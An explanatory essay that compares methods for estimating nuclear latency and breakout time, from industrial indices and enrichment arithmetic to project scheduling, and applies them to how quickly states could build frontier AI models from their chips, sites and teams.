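# Using nuclear latency research to estimate how fast states can reach frontier AI

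## What nuclear latency is and why it is being applied to AI

Far more states have been able to make the material for a nuclear bomb than have built one. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 countries that had plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium at some point between 1939 and 2012. Only ten of them built weapons, though the other 21 had also mastered the hardest part of a weapons programme, at least on a small scale. South Africa later dismantled its arsenal, leaving nine nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

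Nuclear latency is the capacity of a state without nuclear weapons to build them, usually expressed as the time it would need. Scholars have spent about fifty years trying to estimate that time. More recently, a few writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the vocabulary because governments now have similar worries about who could build the most powerful AI systems and how soon.

Japan is the usual example of a latent state. Since 1967 its governments have held to three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them onto Japanese territory. But after the oil shocks of the 1970s, Japan set out to recycle the plutonium in its spent reactor fuel. *Japan and Nuclear Weapons* (Albessard, 2026) describes the scale of this effort as unmatched among the states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. *The Status Report on Plutonium Management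 in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts Japan's stock at about 44.4 tonnes at the end of 2025, with 9.9 tonnes in Japan and the rest in Britain and France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb. The plutonium in Japan is more than 1,200 times that amount. The agency found no sign in 2025 that Japan had diverted any of its plutonium.

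Breakout time is the time a state would need, after deciding to go ahead, to reach a set threshold. In nuclear work the threshold is usually enough fissile material, which sustains the explosion, for one bomb. Alvin Chew's *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, gives the standard version as the time to produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235 at 90 per cent purity. The limits in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran were meant to hold Iran's breakout time at one year. Japan's breakout time depends heavily on which threshold is used. Japan has nearly reached the material threshold, although much of its plutonium is mixed with uranium oxide for use as reactor fuel and would have to be chemically separated. It is further from a working warhead because, according to Albessard, the technologies it has not fully mastered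 include detonation, metallurgy and miniaturisation.

Hedging means deliberately keeping the option to build a capability quickly without building it, but intent is hard to prove. Some analysts read Japan's plutonium programme as a hedge, and there is evidence for this view. Government ministries studied the question of a bomb in 1968, 1970 and 1995, and several prime ministers have asserted that Japan has the means to make one. However, none of those studies recommended a weapons programme, and Albessard concludes that nobody can prove a coordinated strategy of latency at the top of government. Official statements do not settle the question either. In August 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that her administration "firmly maintains" the three non-nuclear principles, but as Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Vows to Maintain 3 Nonnuclear Principles* (2026), she would not say whether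 they might come under review when the government updates its security documents. Japan is therefore certainly latent but only arguably a hedger, because outsiders have to guess at its intentions.

Denial means withholding or destroying the inputs a rival needs, through export controls, sanctions, sabotage or strikes. Other countries mostly helped Japan get those inputs. British and French plants, under contract to Japanese utilities, separated the 34.5 tonnes of plutonium that Japan still holds abroad, more than three quarters of its stock. If Britain or France refused to send it to Japan, that would be a mild form of denial.

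### Why the material is the bottleneck for a bomb

A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split other nuclei. Only a few materials can sustain this reaction. The two most important, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, are uranium-235 and plutonium-239, and neither is easy to get.

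Natural uranium is only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021). Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a nuclear explosion. The two forms behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by about one per cent, so an enrichment plant has to sort them by weight, typically by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. The IAEA's yardstick for a uranium bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. That much uranium-235 is contained in more than three and a half tonnes of natural uranium, and a real plant needs more because it never extracts everything. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors create it as they burn uranium, and a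 reprocessing plant must then separate it chemically from intensely radioactive spent fuel.

The rest of a bomb is hard engineering too, as Japan's gaps suggest. But the basic physics has been public for decades, and a state that obtains a weapon design still needs fissile material to build a weapon. The plants that make this material are also dual-use, meaning they can serve both civil and military purposes. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a country can become latent without deciding to. This is why researchers who want to know how close a state is to a bomb start by counting its centrifuges and its kilograms of fissile material.

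### How developers make a frontier AI model

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Making a model means finding good values for these weights, which takes several steps.

The first requirement is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Gan writes that compute consists in practice of the chips, data centres and electricity that a developer operates. These take time to assemble even for someone with money. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far at around four months, and the fastest planned schedule for a one-gigawatt site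 at twelve months. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Once the chips are running, researchers spend much of their compute on experiments. They test network designs, mixtures of data and training recipes, usually at small scale, and discard most of them. They apply what they learn to the final training run, in which a great many chips work together for weeks or months. During this run, the network's weights are adjusted as it learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge body of writing and computer code. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but is awkward to use. Researchers then train it further, rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, so that it learns to follow instructions, reason through problems and operate software. This further training can also use a lot of compute.

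Once the model is finished, the developer also needs compute to run it for customers. Gan divides a developer's compute among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. All three use the same chips, and while a developer uses chips for safety research, a competitor may be using its own to improve capability.

Training produces a file of model weights, which can be copied like any other data, and running a model takes far less compute than training it. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their best models on servers they control, where users can send questions and receive answers without having the model itself. Other developers publish their weights. Anyone may download, run and modify these "open-weight" models.

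Distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on some of the stronger model's abilities even when that model is kept secure. According to *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, distillation lets competitors get cheaply to within a generation or two of the frontier, and Chinese companies have depended on it heavily.

The largest difference between the two technologies is that AI is easier to copy. Someone who steals a warhead blueprint still needs an enrichment plant, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. A follower in AI can also learn quite a lot by querying the leader's model, while observing another country's nuclear test does not teach a state how to enrich uranium.

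### What invites the comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. It argues that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material affects a weapon's yield. Both inputs are scarce, expensive, countable, and useful for civil and military purposes. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing, but knowing how many chips a state has still helps an outsider estimate how fast it could develop advanced AI. Finding the chips is difficult because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, they give off no radiation for border detectors to pick up, unlike nuclear material.

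Governments also restrict exports of both inputs. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, restricts trade in equipment for making bomb material, and since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In theory, chips are easier to control because fewer companies can supply them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the nuclear group's list, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. It builds about 60 a year, according to *AI breakout time*, at $200 million to $400 million apiece. But a large stock of chips is already in circulation, and no inspectorate tracks it. Controls also push determined buyers towards smuggling, methods that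 need less compute, and a domestic chip industry.

Frontier AI also loosely resembles nuclear weapons in having a few leaders and a larger number of states that could develop some capability if they had to. The United States and China dominate frontier AI, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) holds that no middle power can match either of them alone. Below them are countries with engineers, data centres and significant AI companies, such as France with its developer Mistral. Most latent nuclear states could afford a bomb and chose not to build one, whereas most second-tier AI states cannot afford to compete at the frontier. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) starts from that constraint and recommends that Europe settle for AI latency, the capacity of a state without a frontier model to build or field a sufficiently capable one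 quickly.

The last similarity is the fear of a sudden dash. The Iran deal's one-year margin was meant to give other governments time to act if Tehran tried to build a bomb. Writers on AI worry that a state that seems safely behind, or has promised to stop, could race ahead before anyone responds. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), stresses that leaders' beliefs about a rival's progress can lead them to attack first, even if those beliefs are wrong.

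*AI breakout time* adds that AI progress speeds itself up, because existing models help researchers build their successors, whereas enriching half a bomb's worth of uranium does nothing to speed up the other half. That difference is real, but nuclear progress also speeds up towards the end, because partly enriched uranium needs much less further work to reach weapons grade. This is one reason Chew puts Iran's breakout time, with its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, well below a year.

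In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think the nuclear precedent is a poor guide to AI arms control. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and relies on infrastructure that outsiders can observe. Civil and military AI are often the same system, so an inspection thorough enough to verify a limit would reveal many of a country's military and commercial secrets. Their objection applies most strongly to treaties. It is a smaller problem for estimating how long a state would need to reach frontier AI, which can be done with roughly accurate counts of chips and power.

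A harder problem for the estimates is that the AI frontier moves, while the nuclear threshold is fixed. The threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 stays the same however many warheads other countries own, but a state that takes two years to build today's best model may still be behind when it finishes. The quantity of interest in AI is therefore usually the length of a lead. The two main questions are how long a lead lasts when it depends on denying a rival chips and know-how, and whether that is long enough to test a model, understand its failures and fix them before training a more powerful one. Leopold Aschenbrenner connected the two in 2024, writing in *The Free World Must Prevail* that "every month of lead will matter for safety too". A developer a year ahead can at least consider using some of that time for safety work, which is much harder with a lead of a few weeks.

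Few published works explicitly apply the nuclear ideas to AI. Ward-Jackson and McBride apply latency, with Japan as their model. *AI breakout time* draws on the Iran deal and proposes keeping permitted AI systems far enough below dangerous capabilities that a cheater would need two to three years to reach them. Gan models a pause between two powers and calculates how long one would have to respond if the other secretly resumed. None of the three estimates how long a particular country would take to build a frontier model, starting from the chips and people it has now. Nuclear scholars have tried to make this kind of estimate for bombs since the 1970s, with mixed success.

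## How nuclear researchers measure latency and breakout time

In September 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, who then ran the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons, though they would also need the fissile material. Other people repeated the number without the condition. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, quotes a 2005 Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons "in several months". He found a similar confusion in academic work, where scholars had mixed up latency with what he calls self-sufficiency, which is whether a state could eventually build a bomb without outside help.

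Researchers have measured nuclear latency and breakout time in four ways. Some score countries on their general industrial capacity, and others list the plants that make fissile material. Engineers have drawn up schedules for whole weapons projects. Governments dealing with Iran have mostly relied on a narrower calculation of how fast known plants could produce enough material for one bomb.

### Scoring countries on their industry

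Stephen Meyer's *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation* (1984) measured latency by checking which countries had ten things a weapons programme needs, including uranium deposits, steel production, electricity, nitric acid, chemical engineers, and specialists in explosives and electronics. Nobody publishes a count of a country's potential bomb engineers, so Meyer used indirect measures of expertise. A country counted as having nuclear expertise if it had run a research reactor for three years. It counted as having expertise in explosives and electronics if it made cars, or if it assembled them and also made radios or televisions. On this basis, 34 states had the latent capacity to build nuclear weapons in 1982.

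Richard Stoll extended Meyer's data to 1992 and counted 48 states. Meyer required a country to have its own uranium, but Stoll assumed that any country could buy it, so some of the apparent spread of nuclear capability between the two counts came from the change in definition.

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke revised the index again in 2007. They removed mining, steel and construction workers, which they thought too common to be informative, and restored a looser uranium test, leaving seven indicators and a score from zero to seven. Trinidad and Tobago scored five in 2001, failing only on uranium and reactor experience. North Korea scored four, failing on chemical engineers, nitric acid and explosives specialists, although it had already separated plutonium from its reactor fuel and would test a bomb five years later. South Africa also fell short of a full score, although it had built six nuclear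 weapons in the 1980s and still held several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Fuhrmann and Tkach point out that Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela scored seven without being able to make fissile material.

The index goes wrong because it adds up easy and hard requirements as if they were interchangeable. A country that can't make fissile material loses at most a point or two, and so does a country that doesn't make televisions. Sagan also objects to the policy conclusions that scholars drew from such data, including Jo and Gartzke's argument that technology was spreading so strongly that enthusiasm for the Non-Proliferation Treaty seemed misplaced. Jo and Gartzke had no direct measure of how nuclear knowledge spread, so they used the logarithm of the number of years since 1938, which rises at the same rate for every country whatever the treaty does.

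*Introducing ν-CLEAR* (Smith and Spaniel, 2020) addresses part of this problem by replacing the simple sum with item response theory, a technique that examiners use to mark tests. A correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of a student's ability than a correct answer to an easy one, and the pattern of everyone's answers shows which questions are hard. For countries, the technique estimates how much each indicator reveals about nuclear proficiency and gives each country's score a margin of error. The resulting ranking is much better, but a government still can't tell from it whether a state is two months or ten years from a bomb.

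### Listing the plants

Fuhrmann and Tkach followed Sagan's advice to look directly at the facilities that make fissile material. They started with the 69 countries that had operated at least one research reactor, since a country without one was very unlikely to build anything more advanced. For each country, they searched trade journals, IAEA records and other open sources for enrichment and reprocessing plants. They included a plant only if at least two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled a country out only if at least five sources indicated that it had never pursued such plants. This excluded 38 countries and left 31, which they treat as having been latent at some point.

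The dataset has an entry for each plant rather than each country, and covers 241 plants in 31 countries. Each entry records when construction began, how long the plant operated, which technology it used and whether it was a laboratory, a pilot plant or a commercial plant. It also records whether the military was involved, whether the state first built the plant in secret, whether inspectors had access and whether another government helped. The number of plants in operation peaked in 1987, when 22 countries were running 99 of them. About 60 per cent of all the plants had military uses. Of the 31 countries, 21 built at least one plant in secret and 27 received foreign help with at least one.

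The totals have changed slightly since. *Nuclear Latency Dataset* (Fuhrmann 2016) lists 253 plants over the same years, and *Influence Without Arms* (Fuhrmann 2024) counts 33 countries. These revisions are small compared with the gap between Meyer's 34 states and Stoll's 48.

The main weakness is the threshold. Fuhrmann and Tkach count any country with one working plant as latent, even if the plant is a laboratory, so Romania and Algeria, with one plant each, are in the same category as Japan. They also describe a much stricter definition by Nelson and Sprecher, who counted only states without nuclear weapons that could make nuclear fuel on a large scale. Only Argentina, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands met this definition, which left out South Africa. Neither threshold is obviously right. Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, argues in *Nuclear "Latency"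 and its Discontents* (2024) that any such threshold is artificial. He describes latency as a continuum and also as the default condition of the nuclear age, since almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it really wanted to.

Because the dataset records plant size, researchers can check whether it matters which sizes count as latency. In *Reactive Latency*, McKinney (2019) tested whether states with latent neighbours were more likely to become latent themselves, treating laboratory, pilot and commercial plants separately. The relationship came close to statistical significance for neighbours with commercial plants, which a single yes-or-no measure of latency might have hidden.

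A list compiled from public sources also misses any plant that a government has kept secret. Fuhrmann and Tkach acknowledge this but think the press has been fairly good at finding hidden plants. But the plants most likely to be missing belong to governments that want a bomb, which are the cases that matter most.

Researchers can turn lists of plants into time estimates by looking at how long past programmes took. A team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, did this in 2005. Sagan reproduces the team's results and regards its study as the most detailed unclassified history of such efforts. Of the 18 countries that had shown interest in centrifuge enrichment, seven had produced material with it, taking an average of 8 years to reach a pilot plant and 14 years to reach significant production. For reprocessing, 13 of 19 countries succeeded, taking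 an average of 6 years to reach a pilot plant and 10 years to reach significant production.

The team thought these periods were representative of current efforts, but Sagan doubts this. The averages combine rich industrial states with poor ones, and early programmes with later ones that had to get around much stricter export controls. They are probably most useful as a warning that many states try and fail, and that successful ones often take a decade or more.

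### Scheduling the whole project

*Swords from Plowshares* (1977), by Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, contains an early and very simple schedule that sorts states without nuclear weapons into three groups. The team estimated one year for nine states, including Japan, West Germany and Sweden, that already had access to fissile material. They estimated four years for fifteen more that had a reactor but no separated material, because these would have to build a reprocessing plant, and at least six years for the rest. They called these figures rough approximations based on American experience.

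Sagan noticed a problem with the four-year figure. Wohlstetter and colleagues assumed that a state could do all the weapon work while it built the reprocessing plant, but that work included turning plutonium into metal, and the state would have no plutonium until the plant was running. Project managers account for such dependencies by finding the critical path, which is the chain of dependent tasks that takes the longest. The time that chain takes is the shortest time in which the project can be finished.

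Suppose a company wants to open a factory. Constructing the building takes ten months. Installing the machines takes four months and can't begin until the building is ready. Training the workers takes six months and can begin at once. A three-month trial run needs both the machines and the workers. The tasks total 23 months, but the factory opens after 17 because the longest chain of dependent tasks is the building, the machines and the trial run. Training the workers twice as fast would not change the opening date. If the company buys a finished building instead, the longest chain becomes the training and the trial run, which take nine months, so removing ten months of construction brings the opening forward by only eight.

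The same logic applies to a rival who wants to slow the company down. Training can slip by up to eight months without delaying the opening, but each month of delay to the original building makes the factory open a month later.

In *Anatomy of a Project to Produce a First Nuclear Weapon*, Harney, Brown and colleagues (2006) built a schedule for making a uranium bomb, from refined ore to final assembly. They estimated the time, labour, energy and money that each task would need, at a normal pace and at an expedited one. Their model state can also choose among production technologies, and the quicker ones use more of its limited resources. According to Sagan, the schedule has 196 tasks and ends with six weapons. It takes 338 weeks at a normal pace, or about six and a half years, and 260 weeks in a crash programme, or just under five years. The crash programme saves only about 23 per cent of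 the time because extra resources help only where they shorten the critical path. A state that already had a prototype enrichment plant would still need 216 weeks, or about four years, to produce a first weapon.

Like Wohlstetter's team, Harney and colleagues took their durations from American experience, and Sagan thinks this could distort the estimate in either direction. Most new programmes would probably be less well organised than the American one, so they could take longer. But the schedule also includes the careful testing and reliability checks that American designers adopted during the Cold War. A government in a hurry could skip much of that, or finish many of the tasks in secret before it had any fissile material, so the four-year estimate may be dangerously optimistic for anyone trying to stop it from building a bomb.

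A schedule of this sort gives a single estimate for each scenario, although nobody knows exactly how long any task will take. Sweeney (2014), in *Nuclear Weapons Latency*, a doctoral dissertation at Texas A&M University, replaced the fixed durations with uncertain ones. Sweeney's tool represents a project as a network of steps and simulates it many times, each time drawing a random duration for each step from a plausible range. The resulting spread of completion times shows the expected time and how far off it might be.

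Uncertainty also changes the expected time itself. If two tasks run side by side, and each is independently as likely to take four months as eight, the expected time to finish both is seven months, because there is a three in four chance that at least one takes eight. A schedule based on each task's average would give six months. A project with many parallel tasks therefore tends to run later than a schedule based on averages suggests.

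Sweeney checked the tool against the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, and against the Pakistani and South African programmes. The surprising result for Pakistan was that the engineer A. Q. Khan changed the country's route to a bomb but may have had little effect on how long it took. This can happen when outside help speeds up one route but another would have finished at about the same time. The checks are weaker than a real test because the outcomes were already known, and nobody can run an experiment on a future weapons programme.

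The tool is probably better at comparing options than at predicting dates, because many of the errors in its estimates are the same for every option. In *A Nuclear Weapons Latency Computational Tool*, Charlton presents it partly as a way to judge how much a particular sale or development of nuclear technology would add to the risk. Sweeney found that either of two reprocessing technologies would shorten South Korea's time to a bomb, and that commercial enrichment would shorten it most.

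NSSPI, the nuclear security institute at Texas A&M that ran the project, also planned for the estimate to reflect a state's motivations and its willingness to spend resources. The finished tool does this only in part. It assumes that the state has already decided to build a bomb, and that the user knows the possible routes and can estimate how long each step takes. Intentions can then affect which route the simulated state picks. Sweeney tried a formula that weighs the attractions of each route and found that it might improve the estimate in some cases, but it required many more assumptions.

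### Timing the material

Diplomats usually ask only about breakout time to the material threshold. For enriched uranium, analysts calculate this from separative work, the standard measure of the effort needed to separate uranium-235 from uranium-238. They estimate how much separative work the state still needs to reach the 25-kilogram threshold, then divide that by the amount its enrichment plant can do in a year.

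Partly enriched uranium shortens the time so much because most of the effort comes early. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. To reach 4 per cent, roughly the level most power stations use, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other atoms, leaving seven uranium-235 atoms in 175. Removing another 140 brings the uranium to 20 per cent, and 23 more bring it to 60 per cent. Going from 60 to 90 per cent means removing only about four more.

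Separative work isn't exactly proportional to the number of atoms, but it follows a similar pattern. The shares below come from the standard formula, assuming the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. The last column applies them to a hypothetical plant that would need a year starting from natural uranium and has enough material at each enrichment level for one bomb.

| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Time remaining |
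|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7 per cent) | none | 12 months |
| Enriched to 4 per cent | about 66 per cent | about 4 months |
| Enriched to 20 per cent | about 90 per cent | about 5 weeks |
| Enriched to 60 per cent | about 98 per cent | about 9 days |

A state in a hurry can leave more uranium-235 in the waste, which reduces the enrichment work but requires more starting material. Analysts who allow for this often estimate that uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already had about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach weapons grade.

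The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal used this arithmetic to work backwards from a one-year breakout time to limits on Iran's enrichment. Before the deal, American officials had put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Iran agreed to enrich uranium with only about 5,000 of its oldest type of centrifuge, to go no higher than 3.67 per cent, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium in the gas form that centrifuges use. That much gas contains about 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of what a bomb requires by the IAEA's measure. To make a bomb quickly, Iran would therefore have had to start largely from natural uranium and do most of the enrichment with a small number of inefficient machines. Critics replied that Iran could finish sooner by reinstalling centrifuges it had put into storage, and the one-year estimate depended on assumptions about steps like this.

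The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, installed better centrifuges and started enriching to 60 per cent in 2021. Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's senior policy official, told Congress in February 2023 that Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months to about 12 days. In July 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said it was one or two weeks. Faster machines contributed, but the stockpile alone could account for most of the fall. In the table, the breakout time of a plant with fixed capacity falls from a year to nine days when the plant starts with 60 per cent uranium.

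The estimate of weeks covers only the material. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need several more months to turn the material into a weapon. The Iranian figures are much shorter than the four years in Harney and colleagues' schedule because they cover less work. The schedule begins with only a prototype enrichment plant and ends with a finished weapon, while the Iranian estimate begins with large working plants and a stock of highly enriched uranium and ends before any weapon work.

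Hidden plants are a more serious problem. The calculation uses the centrifuges and stockpiles that inspectors know about, so a secret plant could make the estimate far too long. Iraq is the usual example. Sagan recounts that after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's covert programme had been much closer to a bomb than the CIA had estimated. Ford thinks concealment is getting easier. The estimate can also be too short, since it generally assumes that the machines work properly and nobody interferes.

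Breakout time also doesn't measure how likely a state is to build a weapon. For several years before Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran was within weeks of having enough material for a bomb, but as far as American intelligence could tell, it had not decided to build one.

### The politics that the estimates leave out

Sagan argues that political scientists neglected the technology that determines how fast a state can get fissile material, while engineers studied that technology closely but ignored how badly leaders wanted a bomb and whether their organisations were competent to build one. He concludes that a general measure of latency is probably unattainable, because two states that start with the same equipment may take very different lengths of time to build a bomb.

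Some of the differences come from how governments work. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that nuclear programmes in highly personal dictatorships take longer and fail more often. In Romania, the president's wife, Elena Ceaușescu, ran the nuclear programme and hired scientists largely according to whether they would support her candidacy for a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In Egypt in the 1960s, Gamal Abdel Nasser kept the programme short of money, partly because its head was an ally of his main rival. But the pattern is too unreliable to build into a formula. Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq was corrupt and ruled by fear, yet its programme got further than outsiders thought. North Korea, which Hymans places in the same category as Romania, built nuclear weapons.

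The time a state needs to build a bomb also depends on what kind of bomb it wants. Outsiders often say that Japan could build one in six months to a year. Sagan cites a reported internal Japanese study, done after North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, that estimated three to five years. That study assumed a warhead small enough to fit on a missile, along with a new reactor and a larger reprocessing plant. Both estimates could be right because they describe different goals.

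Technology and motive also affect each other, which makes it hard to estimate one while holding the other fixed. A frightened government will spend more and finish sooner. When a state is already close to a bomb, officials who want one have a stronger argument, because they can say the work is nearly done. If those officials hold power only briefly, they are also more likely to finish before they lose it.

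Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed statistical research on which states seek the bomb and warned against using it hastily in policy. One problem is that nobody can say exactly when many programmes began or ended, and researchers rarely check whether different dates would change their findings. This uncertainty also weakens any average of how long past programmes took. The studies often leave out prestige and bureaucratic power too, and researchers choose datasets because they are convenient. The record gives some reason for caution about using capability to predict which states will build a bomb. Of the 24 states that Wohlstetter's team placed within four years of a bomb in 1977, only South Africa and Pakistan went on to build one, while most analysts believe Israel already had.

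Since then, Fuhrmann has tried to add motive to the plant data by coding each programme's aims, separating states that race for weapons from states that keep their programmes restrained. The distinction matters a good deal for how rivals respond to a latent state. For Brazil, Fuhrmann could use a once-secret National Security Council document from 1978, in which officials valued nuclear latency for the bargaining power it brought. An analyst estimating how soon a rival might break out today has to judge its aims without such documents.

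## Calculating how long a state would need to build a frontier AI model

As with Japan and the bomb, the time a state would need to build an AI model depends heavily on the target. One small team took three months to turn a freely available model into one that competes with leading American models on legal and tax work, while one estimate is that Europe would need a decade to become fully digitally independent. Each method for estimating nuclear latency has a rough equivalent for AI, but anyone using one must first specify which model would count as success.

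### Choosing the threshold

The most demanding threshold is matching the best model in existence. In November 2026, two American models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked highest on the capability index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of its findings. Leading developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so a state aiming for this threshold would not know how large a project to plan.

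Matching last year's frontier is much easier, because the target is fixed and other developers have often released a model that is as good. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. By that measure, any state with enough chips to run a large model can download one that matches last year's frontier. The delay is longer in some fields. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

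Ward-Jackson and McBride set a lower bar for Europe, a model that is "good enough" in a crisis. Such a crisis has already happened. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic in June 2026 to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models everywhere, and governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. A month earlier, Ward-Jackson and McBride had argued that European governments should agree in advance which events would trigger a rapid build-up, with something like NATO's collective defence clause. Time governments spend arguing over whether a disruption counts as a crisis adds to the breakout time.

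Whether a model is good enough also depends on the job. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is probably good enough for drafting documents or answering questions from the public. It was much weaker than the leading American models at hacking in British and American government tests summarised by Woodward and Rogoyski. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, the leading American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest models finished it six or seven times. A government that wants to find the holes in its own software before a well-equipped attacker does may need a model closer to the frontier. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance about a June 2026 workshop, describes the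 line between these uses as critical to national AI plans and often unresolved.

### Counting what a state has

Several organisations rank countries by their readiness for AI. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, for example, covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation, and regulation. In its 2023 figures, Singapore and Denmark score above the United States, and China scores well below all three. That is reasonable for an index meant to show how well an economy could absorb AI. Using it to judge who could build a frontier model would repeat the mistake of the old nuclear indices, in which Trinidad and Tobago outscored North Korea. Good schools and sound regulation would offset a lack of chips in a country's score, but the country would still need the chips to train the model.

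The most important asset to record in an AI version of Fuhrmann and Tkach's list of plants would be installed chips, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power). In *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute report, Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent everywhere else. Only 32 countries host data centres built for AI.

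The list should record who controls the chips as well as where they are. Five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is outside the United States. A government could try to requisition chips on its own soil, and many may be available, since Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI labs use less than half of the world's supply. But chips that belong to a foreign cloud company may stop working properly once that company withdraws its software and engineers.

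The list should also include domestic chip output, which determines whether a state can add chips after suppliers cut it off. China is the main case. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, a ratio it expects to fall to 11 by 2028. It also expects Nvidia's computing power per unit of memory to rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times over the same period. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

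Electricity is less of an obstacle at moderate scale. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, uses about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At the same ratios, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 160 megawatts and cost $5 billion. Many countries could supply that much power, but fewer would want to pay for the chips.

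Experienced teams are harder to count. One approach is to list the developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications), roughly the scale of the original GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI keeps such a list, which includes American models and Chinese ones such as ByteDance's Doubao-pro. But a cut-off based on compute misses teams that build capable models with less of it. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2 took about 4 x 10^24 operations, less than half the cut-off, although DeepSeek's staff are among the most capable outside the United States. Researchers would do better to record both how well a team's models perform and how much compute it used.

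### Laying out the project

A frontier AI project has five main steps: getting chips, building a site for them, running experiments, doing the final training run and refining the result. The schedule below assumes a final run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It allows 12 months for the site, based on the fastest announced plans for very large data centres, four months for experiments, which is a guess, and about five months for the final run. *GPT 6*, a commentator's page, provides a rough precedent for refinement. It puts the start of training for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about January 2026, the end of the main run at about July and the release on 3 September.

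| Step | Length | State with chips | State without chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and site | 12 months | already done | months 0 to 12 |
| Experiments | 4 months | months 0 to 4 | during construction |
| Final run | 5 months | months 4 to 9 | months 12 to 17 |
| Refinement | 2 months | months 9 to 11 | months 17 to 19 |

The state without chips has twelve months of extra work but finishes only eight months later, because it can run its experiments on a small or rented cluster while builders finish the site. So the experiments are no longer on the critical path, and could slip by up to eight months without delaying the model. Each month's delay to the chips or the site delays the model by a month, which is why export controls target the chips.

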